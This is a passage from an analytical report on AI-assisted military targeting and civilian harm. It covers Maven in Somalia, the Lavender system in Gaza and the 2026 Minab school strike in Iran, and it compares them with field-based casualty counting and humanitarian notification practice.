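Other changes happened at about the same time. In March 2017, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Forces there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2021) reported that Trump removed most of the Obama administration's restrictions on drone strikes.

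The new, looser rules alone could explain much of the increase. They were already in force for about the last eight months of the "before" period, which makes that period hard to interpret. Comparing strikes from April to November 2017 with those in the following months would better separate the effects of the two changes, although eight months might contain too few strikes for a firm result.

The troops also did not always use Maven. The operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. A contractor later helped them get some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. The date the software arrived is therefore a poor guide to when it began to affect strikes.

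The Intercept acknowledges these limits, saying it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The investigation found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair challenge to those who promised both, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no data from Somalia to support this.

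#### What relatives knew

One strike in the "after" period shows what information the military lacked. On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, set off with her four-year-old daughter Mariam to visit her brother. He had planned to collect them, but she couldn't reach him by phone, so they accepted a lift from some men in a pickup, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). A US strike hit the pickup and killed Luul and Mariam.

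The next day, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and assessed that no civilians had died. The Intercept (2019) reported that the command took a year to admit that the dead included a woman and a child. The woman's family knew why she was in the pickup, but they could hardly have warned anyone, because she had arranged the lift that morning. Their knowledge would have been most useful after the strike, when they could have corrected the official account within days.

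No public record shows whether Maven processed the video of that pickup. The problem of whom the military interviews about civilian deaths has also persisted since the early software. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, citing Al Jazeera, describes reports that 10 to 12 civilians died near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025. Africa Command confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November, but said the evidence did not show that the strikes had probably caused the deaths. It did not say whether its staff had interviewed victims, relatives, hospital workers or local officials.

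The command may be right about those deaths. There was ground fighting in the same area, and the UN-led network that recorded 12 civilian deaths between 16 and 18 November could not determine who was responsible for each. Witnesses could help by giving the time and place of each death, which the three-day total does not show.

#### How accurate was early Maven?

The first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration with military units, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. She writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. That made Somalia a convenient place to test the software, although mistakes were no less dangerous for Somali civilians.

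More than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to Kraus. Bot Mutiny cites figures from Manson's book that put the first-generation models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The Intercept does not apply the lower figures to Somalia.

Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, against about 60% for Maven, and that the software's rate could fall below 30% in snow. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) also gives a figure of roughly 60%, which it attributes to Pentagon data. The software figures are for older computer-vision models and should not be used to judge current ones.

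The two figures also measure different things. If more than half of all detections are wrong, staff will waste time on false alarms. A model that recognises only 60% of tanks will miss the other 40%, but nearly everything it marks as a tank could still be one. Neither figure measures how well anyone can tell a fighter from a farm worker. Even recognising every pickup in Somalia would not have revealed that Luul Dahir Mohamed had asked for a lift.

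### Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, the main dispute concerns software that identifies people rather than objects. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, *Local Call*, on a system called Lavender. His account relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war that followed the 7 October attack.

According to the officers, Lavender identified traits shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the groups' armed wings. Being in a chat group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could raise the score. The system marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged the system 90% accurate.

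If that rate held for everyone on the list, 3,700 of the 37,000 would not have belonged there. The total doesn't show how many of them Israel attacked. It depends on the score commanders required, since lowering the threshold adds more people with weak connections to an armed group.

The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty seconds is too short to consult a human source, and checking the target's sex would not reveal most of the errors the officers described.

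The people misidentified in those errors included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. The last mistake is close to the one in Takhar, where analysts wrongly thought that a phone had changed hands. In Gaza, the software still linked a phone to its former owner after someone else had started using it. In both cases, a neighbour might have known who was using the phone.

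The reported accuracy check may have missed such errors. Abraham does not report that staff asked anyone in Gaza about the people in the sample. If they compared the list with the same phone and surveillance records that Lavender used, a mistake in those records would have made a wrong entry look correct. The true error rate could then have been higher than 10%.

The officers also described tracking marked men to their homes and bombing the homes, sometimes after the men had left. Even when the military had identified a man correctly, it needed to know whether he was at home that night and how many others were in the building. A resident could have known, but contacting one would have endangered the resident and might have warned the target. As the Shin Bet inquiry showed, Israel had also entered the war with a weak network of agents in Gaza.

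The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules.

Part of this disagreement may be about wording, because a database that ranks people by their links to militants can serve as a list of suspects. The disagreement over review is factual, since analysts either looked for independent evidence on each person or spent 20 seconds on him. The accounts of six officers with access to the process are substantial evidence, but the officers were anonymous and may not have seen how every unit worked. Logs showing when staff opened and approved each file, and which other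 reports they consulted, could settle the question.

The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* argues that Israel has partly handed the verification of intelligence to machines, and that faster targeting has increased the pace of civilian deaths. It does not treat AI as the sole cause, and the officers' account supports this, since commanders chose how long to spend on each name and how many bystanders they were willing to kill. Had they spent a day checking each person, the same software would have led to fewer strikes and probably fewer mistakes.

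### Why these cases cannot give a rate

In each of these places, the technical data recorded some facts correctly. One phone had called another, a man had loaded containers into a car, and a vehicle was on the road at Barisha. Any mistakes came from what people or software inferred about identity and purpose. Local people often had a better explanation, but the available accounts seldom show anyone asking them for it before the attack.

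A 2026 essay on Lawfare, a legal and security site, similarly argues that the common problem in American strikes is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, not whether that process includes AI. Takhar and Kabul support this view, because the process failed there without Maven. But AI can still affect which targets people consider, and how many. At Barisha, people had a decision to make because Maven detected a vehicle they had overlooked, and a scoring system can give reviewers thousands of names when they would otherwise have seen far fewer.

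These strikes became famous because something went wrong and a survivor, journalist or researcher could show it. When a local source persuades an officer to cancel a strike, the public seldom hears about it because there are no deaths to investigate. Strikes that hit the right target without local advice also attract little attention. The cases therefore leave out most of the decisions a researcher would need to compare, and they do not show that asking a resident would usually have prevented the error.

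Larger collections of incidents have some of the same limits. In *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, the journalist Azmat Khan (2021) found that the military attributed only 4% of cases in its own files to misidentification. At the sites she visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Asking people on the ground evidently changed the conclusions about what had gone wrong. But Khan was studying strikes after they had happened, so her figures don't show how many residents would have been reachable, or willing to talk, the day before.

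CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 study from an American research organisation, used incidents from several wars to classify the ways forces harm civilians. This classification can show where an extra check might help. To estimate how often it would help, researchers would also need files on strikes that went ahead correctly and strikes that commanders called off.

A local source prevents an error only if staff can reach someone who knows the facts, that person tells the truth, and the commander believes it. If each condition had a 50% chance of being met, independently of the others, asking would prevent one error in eight. The true odds surely vary by case. Staff probably had a good chance of finding an informed and truthful source in Takhar, where Amanullah was campaigning in public, but little chance of reaching anyone who knew the facts at Barisha once the raid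 had begun. False reports would also lead commanders to cancel some justified strikes, or to approve strikes on a source's personal enemies.

Existing records may not even show which strikes involved AI. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, but when Airwars (2026) and *The Independent* asked about his death, a spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI.

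## What went wrong in the Minab school strike of February 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had been a school for about ten years, but US records still listed it as part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The target in Minab was a building, whereas in Takhar and Kabul US forces had misidentified people on the move.

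US Central Command ordered an investigation in March, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by mid-October. Most of what outsiders know about the American side therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. The officials agree that the record was out of date, that an analyst had noticed changes at the site, and that this information never reached the people choosing targets. They are less clear about who should have caught the mistake in the last days before the war.

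### The strike and its victims

Saturday is a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40, teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. At 10.15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10.45, but a father said he arrived at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when a missile hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both could be right, since a photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. But a munitions specialist told Reuters that images and videos suggested several strikes at nearly the same time.

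Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The Associated Press could not verify how many munitions hit the school itself, but found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

Counts of the dead differ.

| Who gave the figure | People killed | Children among them |
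|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, early March | 168 | At least 110 |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, from open sources | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |

The first row comes from Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), which notes that the judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead pupils but broke them down into 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. The second row adds up the figures of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, which *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, attributes to state media. Someone may have mistaken the total of 168 dead for the number of children.

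The prosecutor's full list of victims includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one of the teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

Airwars has the best-supported count, because it established the names of 157 of the dead, including 123 children, all 13 or younger. The Associated Press found that the school taught both boys and girls, in separate rooms. These findings address two objections that the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand raised on Fox News in March, before Airwars had established the names. She said that only sources in the regime had confirmed any numbers, and asked what 65 boys had been doing in a girls' school.

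### How the building changed

Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the naval base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. Bloomberg reports that the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, rows where pupils assembled, and play markings on the ground.

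Anyone who searched for the school by name could also have seen the change. The school had an official website, and Stewart and Ali used archived copies of it in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

This makes Minab an easier case than the hypothetical compound with the flour merchant, because the playground and separate entrance were signs of the building's use that an analyst could see from above.

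Bloomberg reported in June that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times). *The New York Times* had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but none of them updated the database.

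Published accounts do not quote the analyst's remark. A remark that mentioned only new walls would have given a colleague a reason to look again, while one saying that the building appeared to be a school would have given a reason to take it off the target list. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this did not become widely enough known across the agencies involved, and the staff who developed targets did not know it.

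### MIDB and MARS

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. It stores basic intelligence on military sites around the world, along with the national target lists and the no-strike lists, which cover protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Correcting the Minab record could therefore have moved the building from a target list to a no-strike list.

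The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which automates more of the work. The replacement is years late. Both systems are in use, but targeting still relies on MIDB, which the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, treats as the authoritative source. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs.

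MIDB's weakness comes partly from a shortage of staff. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update the most important of several thousand outdated records, even with new satellite images.

The same problem arose in Iran, where analysts updated mobile and high-threat targets first and did not finish the rest before the war, according to CNN's reporting as summarised by Aydogan (2026). That order made military sense because a missile launcher can move overnight and can shoot back. But the use of a fixed building can also change, and the analysts left many such sites unverified.

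The no-strike list was unreliable too. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. The centre was updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

All of these faults could have occurred without AI. Maven would have received a different label if the analyst's tool had sent its remarks to MIDB or if a later reviewer had corrected the record.

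### The last days before the war

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The plan was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on the target list. Staff entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Guard facility, into Maven with other potential targets, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists and assess how well each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

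Time pressure that week cannot explain why the label had survived several reviews after 2019.

The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The inquiry officials could not say where that expectation came from.

CNN's sources put more of the responsibility on senior commanders. The Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that records were years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*, which quotes the CNN story. Three people told CNN that commanders went ahead anyway. Two of them said commanders did so for "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the school strike.

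Both accounts can be true, because the warnings CNN described were attached to records in MIDB and MARS, while the staff Bloomberg described were working in Maven. People later in the targeting process may never have seen the warnings, or may have assumed that a target on the approved list had already passed a check. Access logs could show who opened the Minab record, whether a warning was on the screen, and who dismissed it.

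A warning about a record's age also doesn't show whether the site has changed. Much of the intelligence on the war's first targets was more than ten years old, according to CNN, so similar warnings probably appeared on many records, and most of those sites may still have been military. An officer who saw hundreds of identical warnings would have had little reason to single out the one for this site, whereas the analyst's remark from 2019 was about this site in particular.

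### Target vetting

Target vetting checks the information behind each target. US doctrine calls it an "optional process" that a commander may order once a command such as Central Command has put together its target list. Reviewers look at any disagreement over what a target is and at any new images of it.

One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Vetting was optional, but Bloomberg reported that Central Command did vet targets before the operation, so the option to skip it may not have decided the outcome. Either staff vetted the Minab site and missed the school, or they left the site out and vetted only part of the target list.

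Vetting works only when reviewers examine evidence other than the record. *The New York Times* found that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. The age of the images can't be the whole explanation, because commercial satellites had photographed the walls and the playground by 2018, so an image from 2019 should already have shown them. A reviewer could have spotted the school by studying the old image closely, but would have missed it by checking only that the building was still there.

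Staff would normally also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If something looked odd, they would commonly have had computer-vision software compare old and new images of the site. The officials didn't know whether anyone had asked for that comparison. The software might well have detected the new walls, but only if someone had been suspicious enough to use it.

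### The civilian harm mitigation team

A civilian harm mitigation team, which studies the civilians around a target, could have approached the site differently. The Pentagon built up these teams after the Kabul strike of 2021. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes staff who watch people going in and out of a building to work out whether it is, for example, a headquarters or a school.

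By the time of the Iran war, Hegseth had cut most of this workforce. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. NPR reported that the number of specialists across the Pentagon and its commands fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. Bloomberg's sources described a cut of roughly 90% across several teams, to fewer than 20 people. Straight Arrow News reported that Central Command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

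The commanders had advised against the cuts. In early 2025 Hegseth gave them three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small central office, or close the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that nine commands chose the first option, which cut the least, and two rejected all three. Central Command asked to keep a full staff of 16 and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification".

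That memo is useful evidence because Central Command wrote it about a year before the strike, without the benefit of hindsight. But it was a general prediction and does not prove that the missing staff would have found this school.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Bloomberg's sources said this was because there were too few people and because planners decided not to involve the team. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

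Ten people each working a 70-hour week could have spent about 42 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent about four. Forty-two minutes is enough to look at a recent image and search a map in Persian. Four minutes might be enough to find a school with its own website, but only if the reviewer knew to look for one. A small team could also have checked fixed sites in towns before remote missile bases. But even a full team would have made no difference if planners had excluded it from the process.

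In August, the Pentagon was considering an increase to about 70 specialists, but Hegseth had not approved it.

### "Humans, not AI"

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blamed the people who had gathered and analysed the intelligence. They said the compound was a deliberate target, meaning one that staff choose in advance, and thought it had probably come from a list compiled over decades. A simple internet search could have prevented the strike, and they thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can read far more than a human team.

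Much of this has held up. The mistake stemmed from a wrong label from years earlier, and nothing published suggests that a computer-vision model mistook a playground for a naval base. Cohen and colleagues reported in March that, according to preliminary military findings, Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated information.

But the mistake need not be attributed to humans or AI alone. When staff expect software to check data for them and it doesn't, both the staff and the way they use the software have contributed. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg about over-reliance on Maven. The officials' account deserves more weight on that point, although they too were anonymous and could reveal only part of what they knew.

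A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data it puts into Maven. They added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract promises.

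Palantir's statement may therefore be accurate without settling the matter. Software can work as specified and still mislead people who believe it does more.

The inquiry officials described behaviour that resembles an error of omission, a kind of error that the aircraft experiments could not measure. But their account is second-hand, and we cannot tell from it whether the staff who handled the Minab target were among those who expected Maven to flag old data.

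It is also hard to say what would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand from the same database would have had the same wrong label. They might have struck the school anyway, or prepared a shorter target list that left it out. A slower process would have given them longer to notice the playground, but earlier reviewers had more time and either missed it or noticed it without correcting the record.

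### Checks added to Maven afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. The functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies.

This shows that Palantir could build such a check, and it weakens the argument that AI can only make targeting errors worse. Software that compared every target with public maps would probably have found the Minab school, and fatigue would not have affected it after the first 500 sites. In June, the Pentagon introduced a project using AI agents for this kind of work.

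The new functions can help only if they have access to the relevant information, including remarks in tools that have no link to MIDB, and if someone acts on the result. If CNN's sources are right, commanders set aside warnings before the strike to save time, and they could do the same with a warning from Maven. One remedy would be to block a flagged target in the system until a named officer records why it is still valid.

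The number of alerts is a poor measure of whether the new check works. A better test would be to run the check on the target list as it stood on 27 February, with the same data sources, and see whether it flags the school and how many genuine military sites it also flags.

### The UN mission's finding on verification

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike. It also concluded that US forces failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026).

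The mission found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. In its view, the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and the attack was therefore indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission pointed to the murals, school signs and playground, all publicly visible before the strike.

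The mission is not a court, and its standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. It had satellite images, videos and interviews, but US officials did not respond to its requests for information and a meeting. It therefore had to judge what American commanders knew without hearing from them.

CNN's reporting matters most on the question of what commanders knew. If they dismissed warnings that their records were years old, they knew there was some risk of error. But a general warning about old data is weaker evidence of this than a warning about this building, and no published account shows that the analyst's remark reached a commander. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited sources who said leaders had still not ordered a standard intelligence review of the strike. Such a review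 could have helped establish who knew what.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made", and in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the inquiry's report until after the elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had draft bills that would force the report's release.

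### What a local source could have added

Thousands of people in and around Minab could have told the Americans that the building was a school. Teachers worked there, and parents, including Guard officers on the neighbouring base, sent their children there. An Iranian teachers' union representative who works internationally described to the Associated Press a network of more than 30 schools with the same name.

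The school operated openly, so no secret agent was needed to identify it. American officials had some of this information from 2019. The failure was that the information was not connected to the target record.

No published account shows that anyone consulted a human source about the site, or that software replaced one. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB and MARS, told Bloomberg that its analysts draw on all types of intelligence, including human intelligence, but this general statement does not show what they used for Minab. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI reduces the use of human sources, and much stronger evidence that a military can have local knowledge and still act without using it.

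A report from a resident might have had no more effect than the analyst's remark. If someone in Minab had told an American contact in 2020 that the building was now a school, and the contact had filed the report in a system not linked to MIDB, the label would have stayed the same. More sources would have helped only if one of their reports had reached someone with the authority to change the record.

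A resident could still have supplied facts that satellite images could not. An American planner might assume that a school is empty on a Saturday, but anyone in Minab would know that it was a school day. A resident could also have explained that local children went there as well as those of Guard families. Without that detail, an outsider who heard it called "the Guard's school" could have taken it for a military academy.

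The Pentagon could check whether Minab was a rare case by comparing the other fixed sites on the first day's target list with public maps and with analysts' remarks in the unlinked tools. If many sites showed similar discrepancies, the school would be the best-known result of a common fault. If almost none did, investigators would have more reason to focus on how staff repeatedly reviewed this building without correcting its label.

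## What does humanitarian practice show about replacing local informants with data?

Aid agencies and researchers who record civilian deaths often cannot enter the places they work on, so they rely on satellite images, online posts and phone records. Some have later visited these places and questioned the people there. Their experience suggests that remote data can show where something happened but are much worse at showing who was affected. It also shows that information from local people is easily lost before it reaches those who need it.

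### Counting deaths from the air and on the ground

The US-led coalition that began bombing Islamic State in Iraq in 2014 judged mostly from the air whether its strikes had killed civilians. When someone reported deaths, staff looked for a matching strike in their logs. If they found one, they reviewed drone footage, pilots' videos and sometimes social media. The coalition did not routinely send investigators to the site, citing problems with access and security.

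For *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after Islamic State had lost the territory. For a systematic sample, they went to all 103 sites that aircraft had hit under Islamic State rule in the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and the Aden district of eastern Mosul. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived, and checked each reported death with local officials.

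One in five of the sampled strikes had killed civilians. In the coalition's own data, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes had done so, or one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was 31 times as high. This ratio compares the share of strikes that killed civilians, though some summaries wrongly describe it as a ratio of deaths. In Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview about the investigation, Khan said that she and Gopal had found 75 civilian deaths in the sample, none of which the coalition had acknowledged.

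Iraqi aircraft also bombed these areas, so the coalition did not cause all of the deaths. Coalition analysts agreed to compare the sites with their strike log, and the rate stayed about the same however strictly they matched the locations.

| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
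| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |
| Whole sample | 103 | About 1 in 5 | 75 |

The rate of six strikes in 30 comes from a small sample, but even a true rate of one in ten, close to the lowest that chance would plausibly allow, would be nearly 16 times the coalition's figure. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because all three areas were built-up, while the coalition's total presumably included many strikes in open country. It may also understate the gap, because the sample left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and the families of Islamic State members, who had fled or were in camps.

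In about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal found no Islamic State target nearby. Better access to informants would not have prevented all of these. Gopal told Airwars that the coalition had a better network of informants in this area than in western Iraq, because the dominant local tribe had worked with US forces for years. One of those informants, a local official in Qaiyara, saw a mortar under some trees while out walking and passed on its position. His report was accurate when he made it, but Islamic State moved the mortar before aircraft attacked, and nobody had asked him whether it was still there. The strike killed a couple and three of their children.

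Other mistakes came from misreading video. In September 2015 the coalition bombed the Mosul home of Basim Razzo, an account manager for a telecommunications company, and his brother's house next door. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition published a video of the attack that described the houses as a car-bomb factory, although its internal files called them an Islamic State headquarters.

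Gopal criticised the use of drone footage in which no women or children appeared. Khan had asked officers at the coalition's air base in Qatar whether they took into account that many women under Islamic State did not leave their homes. They told her that a cultural expert contributed to their assumptions, but would not go into detail. Any neighbour could have explained that an empty garden meant little in a city where women stayed indoors. Radio silence from Gaza similarly meant little once Israel had stopped listening.

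The coalition's records had gaps too. Its log put the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, but a video the coalition had posted showed a direct hit on the plant. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told the reporters that finding the truth required "a combination of both" views, from altitude and from people on the ground. Khan and Gopal had also combined the two, using satellite images to make sure they had not missed any destroyed houses and local accounts to exclude those that residents had demolished in revenge.

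### How Airwars grades local reports

Airwars, whose strike counts for Somalia appeared earlier, works between these two approaches. Its researchers mostly read what local people, news outlets and officials publish in the local language, and keep a copy of each source. Airwars' *Methodology* explains how they then grade each incident.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | An armed force has accepted responsibility |
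| Fair | Two or more credible sources report harm, and a force probably or certainly acted nearby that day |
| Weak | Only one source reports it, though often with names or pictures |
| Contested | Sources disagree about who was responsible |
| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another force was probably responsible, or no civilian was harmed |

NATO's system grades the source and the information separately, whereas Airwars gives one grade to the whole event. Airwars's highest grade, "confirmed", also requires an admission, so the 75 deaths in northern Iraq could not have received it while the coalition stayed silent, however many witnesses there were.

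Researchers need local knowledge to apply the grades. In Gaza, people reporting a bombing rarely name Israeli forces, because they assume everyone knows who dropped the bomb. If Airwars required every source to name the attacker, it would mark down credible reports. According to Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023), its Arabic-speaking researchers therefore grade an incident "fair" if at least one of several sources names the attacker. They also match victims' names with the health ministry's lists. When sources dispute whether the dead were civilians, Airwars sets the minimum civilian toll at zero.

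This method misses deaths that nobody has written about. Khan and Gopal counted 13 strikes in central Qaiyara that killed 43 civilians. Khan recalled only two certain matches when she checked the Airwars archive against her sites in the town, though there may have been more. In October 2017 Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 civilians in Iraq, about six times the official figure. The coalition's former commander had called such reports "vastly inflated". The director of Airwars thought they might be far too low, and the visits supported that view for Qaiyara.

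Armed forces may also receive a local report and do little with it. Coalition staff sometimes asked Airwars to help with an allegation, for instance by supplying coordinates. Military documents showed that the coalition had often ignored Airwars's information, and Airwars called the results "underwhelming at best" in Responsible Statecraft's *In many cases, our attempts to help US track civilian deaths* (2022).

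### Telling armies where not to strike

Aid groups also try to prevent strikes on themselves by telling armed forces where they are, which they call humanitarian notification. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, agencies usually send the map coordinates of offices and warehouses, and the routes and dates of convoys, to a UN office that passes them to the warring parties. Some organisations, such as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which runs hospitals in war zones, notify each side directly. Aid workers and hospitals already have legal protection, and notification only helps armed forces recognise them.

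#### Kunduz, 2015

MSF had given US officials the correct coordinates of its trauma centre in the Afghan city of Kunduz, and the coordinates were on the military's no-strike list. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked the hospital anyway, killing 42 people by MSF's count. The crew meant to hit a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away, and the hospital roughly matched the description they had of that building.

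Information identifying the hospital existed but did not reach the aircraft. US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* states that the crew had no ready access to the no-strike database. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), they had taken off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, and a communications failure on the way cut them off from several headquarters. They also could not see a red cross or similar symbol on the building in the dark.

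The gunship began firing at about 2.08 a.m. and continued until about 2.38, although MSF staff started calling US officials at about 2.19. The people inside the hospital knew what was happening, but their message took some 19 minutes to pass through several levels of command to someone who could stop the attack.

Afterwards, US forces loaded no-strike lists onto aircraft before take-off, required staff to use them when choosing targets, and gave MSF direct contact details for commanders, according to Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* (2024). These changes addressed the points where the information had been lost.

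#### World Central Kitchen, 2024

Before its convoy collected food from a jetty in Gaza on 1 April 2024, World Central Kitchen (WCK), a US food charity, sent the Israeli military details of the vehicles, route and staff, with photographs. An Israeli liaison office translated the plan and sent it to Southern Command. That night, drone strikes killed seven people working with the charity.

Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's air force, examined the case for the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) and watched the unedited drone video. He found that the plan was in an annex sent hours after the main order. Israeli investigators found that the plan's details had not reached the drone operators or the brigade directing the strikes. The operators could not see the World Central Kitchen logos on the vehicle roofs at night.

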